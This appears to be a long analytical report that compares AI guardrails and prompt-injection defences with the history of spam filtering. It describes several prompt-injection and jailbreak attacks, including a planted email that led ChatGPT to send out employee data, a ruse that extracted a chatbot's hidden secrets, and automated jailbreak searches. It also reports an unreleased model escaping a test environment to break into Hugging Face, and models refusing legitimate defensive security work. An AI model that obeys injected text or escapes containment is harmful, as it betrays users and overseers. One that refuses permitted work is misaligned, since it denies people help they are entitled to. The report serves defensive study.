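The safeguards were broad because Anthropic chose to block a large safety margin of requests that were probably harmless. For example, in its published rules, Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in; low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign uses, such as debugging. It aims to block everything in the first two groups. It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group, although it doesn't consider those requests very worrying.

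The margin was so wide in biology that the classifier blocked nearly all questions. Anthropic explains that dangerous and useful research can be hard to tell apart. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic kept the broad block and let people use the model for other work in the meantime.

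According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main test, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

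The margin also affected how far users trusted the model. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought it had become less intelligent, according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. An outside test showed that the model was the same but that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with its cybersecurity safeguards than without them, even though paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Paddo adds that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack worked on the fallback model. A false positive may therefore leave a user with a model that is both less capable and easier to attack.

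Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks several times:

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

Kelly quotes the September figure from Anthropic, and the November figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

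The biology update mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. In the autumn, Anthropic still told users to expect "high fallback rates" in computer security. It said its false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of language models, which implies that they were higher for cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says the safety margin was wider because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but more blocks than with Claude Opus 5.

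None of the three reductions shows by itself that the classifiers became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because raising the threshold could produce the same reductions. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally caught harmful requests and that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as strong as before. To judge the tradeoff, outsiders would need the share of attacks missed before and after each change.

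### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Guardrails that look for prompt injections often flag prompts that only discuss them. Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench partly to measure this. They took 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related topics from public collections, and wrote another 600 harmless prompts to look as much like attacks as possible. The 600 included security lessons, role-play and technical documentation.

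Shire and Kim's best detector, a small language model they fine-tuned for the task, had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. But it flagged 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of those they had written themselves.

Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, the detector scored about 63% of the harmless prompts in this test below 0.1, but it was confidently wrong about 32%, scoring them above 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors and kept only those with an F1 score of at least 0.95. Even then, the lowest average false positive rate on the public prompts was 23%.

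They also added harmless lookalikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written but left most of the false alarms on the public prompts. Developers who train on tricky harmless requests they have invented may therefore fix the errors in their own tests and still block real users. Vocabulary alone can cause false alarms. A simple list of suspicious phrases flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts, though it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test.

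Ready-made detectors had similar trouble at their default settings. The false positive rates below cover all 1,472 harmless prompts.

| Detector | Attacks caught in the ordinary test | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 15.2% |

Llama Guard and PromptGuard flagged fewer harmless prompts partly because they flagged fewer prompts of every kind, and neither was built only to detect prompt injections. The rates also come from a stress test, so a company whose customers rarely mention security would see far fewer false alarms, though one that sells security software might see many.

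*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that in early 2025, specialised guardrail products flagged questions in jailbreak templates even when the question was how to make hot chocolate, yet most of them often missed harmful questions asked directly. They had learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak rather than what makes a request harmful, much as a spam filter may learn to penalise the word "free" wherever it appears.

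### Security teams and the "safety penalty"

False positives are especially harmful to people responding to an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article published by Cisco's Talos group, uses its title to mean the time security teams lose when safeguards block legitimate work.

Bianco's main example began in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face's usual cloud-based model refused to help investigate the break-in, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This delayed its response. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch quickly, but Bianco thinks most organisations don't.

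Bianco argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. Defenders once had a good reason to tolerate refusals, since the restricted models were much more capable, but Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of that gap. If so, strict safeguards on one company's model inconvenience defenders more than attackers. But if the best restricted models can still find weaknesses that no open model can, the safeguards keep a valuable capability from attackers. Bianco describes one incident without giving a refusal rate or the length of the delay, so the article shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

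Borges, Price and Levinson (2026), security engineers at Scale AI, studied 2,390 real requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks. Language models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify both kinds of work as benign, so companies may well agree that defenders should get this help and still have models that fail to recognise when defenders are asking for it.

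Telling models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. Scale Labs reports that refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed such statements from prompts that models had refused. Part of that fall may be chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on another try. By contrast, attackers in the logs that Talos collected usually got help after claiming to have permission. The models and requests were different, so both findings may be right. Attackers can also keep rewording a claim until it works, which a defender in the middle of an incident may not have time to do.

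### Which refusals come from the guardrail

The refusals that Borges and colleagues counted came from the language models themselves, so switching off a separate classifier would not have prevented them. A company that wants to know whether its classifier is worth the false positives has to count the classifier's refusals separately from the model's.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found an easy way to separate a guardrail's refusals from the model's. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so they counted those messages as the guardrail's refusals and any others as the model's. They placed the guardrail WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 disguised harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise.

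When the guardrail received the disguised text, it blocked 28 to 30 requests and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail produced only 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the harmful text was inside a picture, it produced none, because WildGuard can't read images. Image spam had got past text filters in the same way. The guardrail's share rose to 99% only when it received the original, undisguised request, which no guardrail would have in real use.

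A guardrail that accounts for only a small share of refusals can still help. With the disguised text, adding WildGuard cut the attackers' success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points. But a company that credits its guardrail with every refusal will overestimate the protection it gets in exchange for the false positives. A high safety score can also come from refusing nearly everything. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the setup with the best score on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

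### Whether companies loosen their guardrails

If guardrails follow the pattern that Schneider described for spam, companies probably sometimes switch them off or make them less sensitive, but there is little direct evidence of this. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* suggests that some vendors may prefer low sensitivity because rejecting harmless requests is worse for them than missing harmful ones, but it gives no example of a vendor doing so.

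Customers often can't turn a guardrail off. Users of Fable 5 can turn off automatic switching to another model, but the classifier keeps running, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. They can apply for an exemption or use another company's model. Hugging Face changed models during its investigation, and one of the attackers in Talos's logs did so after a series of refusals. These two cases suggest that frustrated users are more likely to switch models than to disable a guardrail, but they are too few to establish how often this happens.

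Companies that run guardrails can loosen them, and Anthropic's cuts in Fable 5's blocks show that they have reason to. Customers notice every false positive, but the attacker may be the only one who notices a miss, so companies face steady commercial pressure to block less. A serious incident, or government action like the suspension of Fable 5 in June, can create equally strong pressure to block more.

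### The work of keeping a filter current

Developers had fewer rules to write by hand once spam filters could learn from examples, but, as Fawcett explains, they still had to respond whenever spammers found a new way to distort text. Graham-Cumming kept an extensive catalogue of these tricks. Neither he nor Fawcett is known to have measured how many hours the work took, so it's hard to say how much it exhausted developers.

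By the mid-2000s, one team at a large mail provider such as Hotmail or Gmail could maintain a filter for millions of people who would never have trained their own. Research from those companies shows that they ran shared filters, but not that fatigue with maintaining filters caused the move to webmail. People had other reasons to use webmail, including free storage and access from any computer.

Work on guardrails is already concentrated in this way. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Rewriting the biology rules then took several weeks. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards at least four times in the five months after launch, counting the classifier it replaced in July. A small company would struggle to keep up that pace, so it will probably rely on the model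 provider's guardrail or install a ready-made detector and accept its errors.

Synthetic training examples make some of the work of maintaining a classifier easier than it was for spam. Maintainers still have to decide what to block, and in biology and computer security that takes specialists who can tell dangerous work from ordinary research.

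## Making abuse expensive and senders accountable

A classifier that relies on wording needs updating whenever attackers change their wording. Mail providers also used information that a spammer couldn't change by rewriting a message, such as which computer had sent it, and others looked for ways to make spam unprofitable. Providers usually report the combined effect of these measures, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped contain spam. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Google said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of sender checks from that of text filters.

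### Blocklists and sender reputation

A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. A receiving server can check the sending computer's address against the list and refuse a message without reading it. Reputation systems replace this yes-or-no list with a score based on the sender's past mail. They usually treat new senders as suspect, with good reason. *When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) cites a security company's finding that about 30% of email came from addresses it had not encountered before, and that over 95% of that mail was malicious.

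*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provides the best measurements of a blocklist. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, and checked its computers against one large blocklist. Of 40,864 computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's spam after the computer was listed. Filters that had learned to recognise the campaign's text may have caused some of that drop.

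The researchers also had Storm send spam to their own test accounts. Hotmail refused most of it at delivery, while Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the junk folder. Both kept this campaign out of inboxes very well. Servers that refuse mail at delivery often do so because of the sender's address, so large providers may have achieved similar results with different mixes of sender checks and text filters. Many smaller domains seemed to have no effective protection of either kind.

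Spammers adapted to blocklists too. When providers blocked the spammers' own computers, the spammers began sending through other people's, because a newly hijacked home computer had no record of sending spam. Kanich and colleagues say that this shift led to the large botnets of the 2000s.

The simplest way for an AI company to use reputation is to ban accounts for past behaviour. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million such bans in the second half of 2025.

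### Proving who sent an email

Sender reputation is of little use if spammers can impersonate reputable senders. Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line, but three standards now make forgery harder. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against the domain's published key. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed one of those checks to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails.

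Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after the company began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. In February 2024, Google introduced stricter rules for anyone sending over 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. According to EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication for Bulk Senders*, these senders must meet all three authentication standards, offer a one-click way to unsubscribe, and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of recipients. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Gmail slows down mail from senders who fail certain checks.

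Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports results Google published in October 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion that year, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. These figures measure sender compliance, not how much spam declined. A spammer can register a new domain and authenticate its mail, but complaints then count against that domain instead of an innocent company's.

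Google could impose these rules because Gmail has over 2.5 billion active users, according to tech360.tv, and few businesses can do without reaching them. An AI company has less power over its users, because someone who doesn't want to prove their identity can often choose another company's model or download one.

### Why filtering led spammers to send more

Kanich and colleagues also measured how much money spam made. They changed the links in some of Storm's messages to point to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no payment, and the researchers counted each visit to its purchase page as a sale. In 26 days, almost 350 million emails produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88.

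A simple formula shows how such a business could survive, and why better filters encouraged it to send more. If a spammer sends $N$ messages, the profit is

$$N\left[(1-f)\,r\,m - c\right]$$

where $f$ is the share that filters block, $r$ the chance that a delivered message leads to a sale, $m$ the profit on a sale before sending costs, and $c$ the cost of sending one message. Suppose a better filter cuts the share delivered from 2% to 1%. The spammer can get the same number of sales by sending twice as many messages, which is worth doing as long as the amount in brackets stays above zero. With hijacked computers, $c$ is so small that it usually does. Banday and Jan (2009), in *Effectiveness and Limitations of Statistical Spam Filters*, call this a positive feedback loop and blame it for the many copies of the same spam that people received.

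Storm's pharmacy campaign made about $7.80 in sales per million emails. A spammer advertising somebody else's shop typically kept about half, or $3.90, while hiring a botnet to send a million emails cost just under $80. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves, since anyone who hired the botnet at that price would have lost money. They estimated that the network could sell about $3.5 million of drugs a year, though they warned against generalising from one campaign and 28 sales. If the margins were that thin, adding a few dollars to the cost of sending a million emails would have ended the campaign, whereas a filter that blocked half of the remaining spam might only have led the spammers to send twice as much.

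A similar calculation applies to jailbreakers. If a better guardrail halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, an attacker can compensate by making twice as many attempts, unless each attempt costs money or puts an account at risk.

### The banks that took the payments

A spammer also needs a way to collect money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed nearly a billion links from three months of spam to find out which services the sellers depended on. They then bought drugs, counterfeit watches and pirated software from the advertised shops to learn which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

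The other services were easy to replace. Domain names cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and a server whose operator ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. The researchers found no one who would provide a new card-payment account in under five days. They kept buying for four months after the main study. Many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could identify those banks with a few test purchases, faster than the sellers could replace them. The researchers didn't test the proposal and expected political resistance. It would also work only against spam that sells something.

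Someone who wants instructions for a weapon has no customers whose payments a bank could block. But a company can still use the study's method and look for whatever takes an attacker longest to replace. In an automated search for prompts that get past a guardrail, that is probably accounts, since queries cost very little.

### Charging for email

People had proposed making email itself more expensive long before these studies. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, suggested that senders pay in computing time instead of money. In their simplest version, the sender's computer turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number $x$ and must then find a number $y$ such that

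$$y^2 \equiv x \pmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime number. In other words, $y^2$ and $x$ must leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, finding $y$ takes about a thousand multiplications, but checking it takes only one. Each recipient's address produces a different problem, so a spammer can't reuse the answer. If a harder problem took ten seconds, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day.

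Dwork and Naor realised that this would also stop welcome bulk mail, such as a conference's call for papers. In other versions of the scheme, a central authority holds a secret shortcut to the answers and can process approved mailings for a fee. Recipients can also exempt their friends and any mailing lists they join.

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how high the price would have to be. At the time, people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To reduce spam to 1% of that number, spammers would have to send no more than 250 million messages. If they controlled a million hijacked computers, each could send 250 a day, so each message would have to take

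$$\frac{86{,}400 \text{ seconds}}{250} \approx 346 \text{ seconds}$$

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, and would have needed nearly six hours of computation to send them. Laurie and Clayton also calculated that less computation per email would deter spammers who bought their own computers, and they compared both requirements with the mail sent by about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

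| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack computers |
|---|---|---|
| Most spam allowed per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per message | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Customers who send too much in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who send too much in an hour | 5% | 13% |

The figures for bought computers assume that spammers' machines solve the problems four times as fast as ordinary users' machines. The hourly figures are higher because a spammer's computer can work all night, while many people turn theirs on just before sending mail. Laurie and Clayton concluded that problems hard enough to stop spammers would also stop too many honest senders. An article on the website CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers had made the idea unusable.

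Liu and Camp replied that the computing time required to send a message could depend on the sender's record. In their simulation, senders in good standing had to spend 10 seconds per message, and anyone whose mail a filter had identified as spam had to spend 350 seconds on each of the next 14 messages. Spammers averaged 349 seconds per message and honest senders averaged 52. The honest senders' average was five times the 10-second minimum because the filter wrongly flagged 1% of their mail, and each mistake raised the requirement for the next 14 messages. The scheme also needed a filter that caught 99% of spam, a figure Liu and Camp took from companies that sold filters. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* similarly proposed requiring computation mainly for mail that a filter classifies as spam. Both schemes depend on a filter that can already tell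 spam from legitimate mail fairly well.

### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic's charge for blocked requests resembles Gardner-Stephen's proposal because it applies only when a classifier blocks a request. Requests blocked before the model produced any output used to be free, according to Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback*. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists three categories in which customers pay the model's normal rate for these requests: biology, the development of competing language models, and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free. Anthropic charges only in categories where it has measured few false positives.

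This answers much of Laurie and Clayton's objection. Suppose a classifier blocks a share $f$ of an attacker's requests and $q$ of an honest user's. If their requests are equally long, the attacker pays $f/q$ times as much for blocked requests, averaged over all requests sent. If the classifier blocks half of the attacker's requests and 0.05% of the honest user's, the ratio is 1,000. Laurie and Clayton found that, with a flat price on every email, spammers needed to send only four to eight times as much as the average honest computer.

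However, some honest users are more at risk than the average one. If the classifier also blocks half of a virologist's requests, the ratio is 1, and the classifier burdens the virologist as much as the attacker. The virologist is like the honest bulk sender in Laurie and Clayton's data. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research, but some of these users then avoid the burden only by going elsewhere.

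Software developers may have a similar problem with the rule about private reasoning. Anthropic says blocks under this rule usually come from prompts that ask the model to write out its thinking, for example in a scratchpad before the answer. A developer could put such an instruction in a template that a program uses thousands of times a day. The classifier would be applying its rule correctly, so these blocks might not count as false positives, but the developer would bear the consequences of each one until somebody changed the template.

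Anthropic limits repeated charges for developers who have set up automatic fallback on its servers. For about an hour after a model answers a blocked conversation, the system usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model.

The charge may be too low to deter attackers. To use invented numbers, if an automated search made 330,000 blocked requests of 400 tokens each at $10 per million tokens, the total charge would be $1,320, or $13,200 if each request had 4,000 tokens. That would discourage casual attempts, but Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a successful jailbreak, which is more than either total. A much higher charge would deter more attackers but also make every false positive more expensive.

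An attacker who uses a stolen account avoids the charge because the account's owner pays. Hijacked computers defeated Dwork and Naor's scheme for the same reason. The charge could still help if the owner noticed an unexpected bill.

### Verified access

A company can also exempt honest users from some restrictions after checking who they are, much as Dwork and Naor's authority could approve a bulk mailing. This helps when users claim to have permission, which a classifier can't verify from the text alone.

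Anthropic runs a three-tier Cyber Verification Program for security work. Individuals can apply for one tier, and the other two are for organisations only, with limits of 75 and 25 approved users. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Applicants must attest that they have the security controls Anthropic requires for their tier. Approved users may still have legitimate requests blocked. For biology research with Fable 5, Anthropic had said only that it planned to consider ways to open up access.

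Verification confirms an applicant's identity more reliably than it predicts their behaviour. An approved employee can misuse the access, and an approved account is more valuable to steal than an ordinary one. This may be why Anthropic limits the number of users and asks about security. Verification also favours established organisations, because a student or independent researcher may have an equally good reason to ask a question but find it harder to prove.

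Companies can check later behaviour by making monitoring a condition of access, as Anthropic did when it required 30-day data retention for Fable 5. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service must use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to join the verification programme. Such a condition, like a fee, also deters honest users, including the regulated businesses that struggled with the retention policy.

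### Limiting what an agent can do

Verifying users doesn't help against prompt injection, because the user is the victim. But a developer can use defences that don't require a classifier to recognise hostile text.

One way to make senders accountable is to track where text came from, as email authentication does. The assistant's software labels each piece of text as coming from the user or from outside, and the assistant may use outside text as information but not follow instructions in it. Telling the language model about the labels is weak protection because an attacker can get the model to ignore them, so ordinary code has to enforce the rule. For example, the code could record that an address in a draft email came from a web page and refuse to send the email until the user approves it.

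Another defence is to limit what the assistant can do, whatever it has read. The Atlas agent could not have resigned on a user's behalf if it had been able only to draft emails, not send them. Blocking remote images in email works on the same principle.

Both defences make an assistant less useful. If a user asks it to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from an outside document, so a strict rule would interrupt every legitimate payment. Exempting accounts the user has paid before would remove many interruptions, but not those for new suppliers. Users who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may also stop reading the requests.

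### Checking outputs for a known secret

The remaining option is to check the assistant's output with ordinary code before releasing it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared this with several defences that depend on a model's judgement, but did not test source tracking or limits on an agent's actions. In the experiment, a chatbot's hidden instructions contained three secrets, such as a database access code, and an automated attacker posing as a user tried to extract them. This attack differs from a prompt injection by a third party.

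The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five that worked best and rewrote them for the next round. One early message asked the chatbot to write a script containing its full prompt, but the chatbot revealed only a fragment of its instructions. A rewritten version said that the script needed the real secrets to check whether they had been properly removed, and the chatbot supplied them. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a severe leak, defined as a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Each leaked secret adds 0.3 to the score.

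| Defence | Round of first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening messages with fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Security rules in the hidden instructions | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Telling the model that its own instructions take priority | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the instructions | 277 |
| Checking answers in ordinary code | None in 500 |
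| All of the above | None in 500 |

Screening incoming messages, the closest equivalent of an input guardrail, failed first, after about 390 messages. The tags, which marked where text came from but left enforcement to the model, also failed. In further tests, the two setups with an output check had no leaks. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks in those tests, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. When they removed the output check from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a whole secret.

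The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the output check blocked any answer containing pieces of the hidden instructions, and the scoring system used much the same pieces to detect leaks. If the chatbot had spelled out a password one letter at a time or put it in a simple code, both would have missed it, and the score would still have been zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both systems. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

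A known secret is also unusually easy to protect, because the developer knows the exact string that must not appear. The program only has to search for it, and no argument in the user's message can change the result. A developer can't list every wording of dangerous biological advice. An unauthorised email may contain nothing secret, and whether it is harmful depends on whether the user wanted to send it. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping passwords out of the model's instructions and having separate software use them when needed. The model then has no password to reveal, in code or otherwise, though an attacker may still trick it into asking that software to do something harmful.

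## Where the comparison with spam fails

Developers can limit what an assistant does after it reads hostile text, which mail providers never had to do for people reading spam. Mail providers could assume that a person would judge whatever got through. They could also assume that spam came from strangers, did its harm a little at a time, needed volume to make money and had no other way into the same inbox. Some of these assumptions hold for prompt injection but not for jailbreaks, so each needs testing against both.

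### Strangers and customers

People don't ask for spam and are usually glad to be rid of it, so a spam filter serves the interests of the person who receives the message. The same is true of a prompt-injection classifier and its user, because the attacker is a third party.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the AI company's customer, and the answer they want is the product the company sells. Nobody in the conversation has a reason to report a jailbreak that the classifier misses, and the company can't hide a refusal from the attacker without also hiding it from honest users. The company may also lose a paying customer by wrongly blocking them, whereas a mail provider loses nothing by annoying a spammer. But the company knows more about its customers than a mail provider knows about an unknown sender, because customers have accounts, payment details and a history of requests.

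### Many small harms or one large one

If a filter blocks 99 of the 100 spam messages someone is sent each day, it removes about 99% of the nuisance, because the remaining message wastes a few seconds. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, are an exception because a single one can let a criminal into a company's network.

A jailbreaker who wants one dangerous answer is more like the phisher. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

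$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a guardrail has a 99.9% chance of blocking each attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$ chance of getting the answer they want at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When $p$ is small, the result depends almost entirely on $n$ times $p$, which is why limits on accounts matter so much.

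Whether the harm from prompt injection resembles the harm from spam depends on the target. If an attacker plants an instruction where a million AI assistants will read it and 0.1% of them follow it, the attack has 1,000 victims. A classifier that catches 99% of the copies reduces that to about 10, so the harm adds up much as it does with spam. But an attacker who sends 1,000 different emails to one executive's AI assistant needs only one of them to work.

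### When attempts are not independent

The formula can greatly overstate an attacker's chances. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that used very strong prompt injections. The table compares the results with those expected from independent attempts.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if independent |
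|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This may be because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the attacker has a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest. The success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured.

Researchers have found a similar slowdown with jailbreaks. For a single prompt with a fixed chance of success, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes what happens when researchers average over many prompts. If $S(k)$ is the average success rate after $k$ attempts, then

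$$-\log S(k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. This is a power law, and it approaches certain success much more slowly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law but also attributes its shape to differences between prompts.

If 37% of cases really are immune, a determined attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 would succeed no more often than one who makes 100. A power law fitted to the results for 10 and 100 attempts instead predicts a success rate of about 82% after 1,000. Gray Swan's three figures are too few to show which is right.

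Some attempts also barely differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that try many versions of a request, reports this problem in one of its own experiments. For each harmful request, the researchers sent the same encoded text 100 times to a model with its deliberate randomness switched off, so the responses could differ only through small accidents in how the server grouped requests. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses, because 100 copies of one attempt are a poor test of what 100 real attempts would achieve.

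Attackers can do better than the formula predicts if they learn from their failures. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains how the UK AI Security Institute's automated search does this. The search starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the system blocks, then adds random distortions to the text until some versions get through. It keeps changes to the attack text that increase the share getting through, and gradually removes the distortion until the attack works on readable prompts. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer used a barely blocked email in much the same way.

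Short searches seem to find most of their successes early. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested TAP, a method in which a language model repeatedly refines its prompts. Of the 477 successful TAP attacks on Fable 5, 247 succeeded at the first step, and refinement added much less by the third. The most effective method against the newer Fable 5.1 used no refinement. These results fit the idea that some requests are easier than others, but a few steps of refinement are weak evidence about a search that makes hundreds of thousands of queries.

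### Who acts on what gets through

Recipients acted as a second filter against spam, because they ignored nearly all of what reached them. The Storm campaign sent 12.5 million emails for each sale. Filters stopped many of those, but even if they had stopped 99% of them, only one in 125,000 delivered messages would have led to a sale.

An AI agent may act on a message as soon as it reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, but its list of ordinary tasks included instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new-employee process. Fortune (2025) describes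 how hidden commands on a web page could lead an agent to share a user's emails or empty their bank account.

Newer models are much harder to fool. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are a fair sample of what an attacker would try. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

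The setting can matter as much as the model. Willison (2026) describes an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that did not reveal a secret in 6,000 attempts to extract it. But VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Willison still advises against using an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because failed attacks don't rule out a better one.

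In a jailbreak, a person usually reads the answer, but this protects nobody because that person wanted it. The attacker's lack of skill provides some protection, since someone who gets instructions for a weapon must still notice any mistakes and do the physical work. This protection is weaker for hacking, because an AI agent can write the code, run it and correct its own errors.

### Attackers who need only one answer

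Spammers had to send many messages because so few recipients bought anything. That volume gave mail providers many copies of each message, many complaints, and time to block the sending computers. An attacker who needs a single answer from a language model may leave only one example for a classifier to learn from.

The search for a jailbreak can still be easy to notice. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifier took 660,000 queries, so most of the evidence would appear before the attack worked. Someone who learned the finished technique wouldn't have to search. A company is therefore much more likely to notice the person who discovers a jailbreak than the people who copy it.

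An attacker may also need more than one answer. Making a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, and a technique that helps with only one of them may be of little use. Anthropic's bounty programme tested this by asking for answers to eight questions. Other attackers, such as the bulk-mail operator in Talos's logs, do need volume. The spam comparison works well for them because slowing them down directly reduces the harm.

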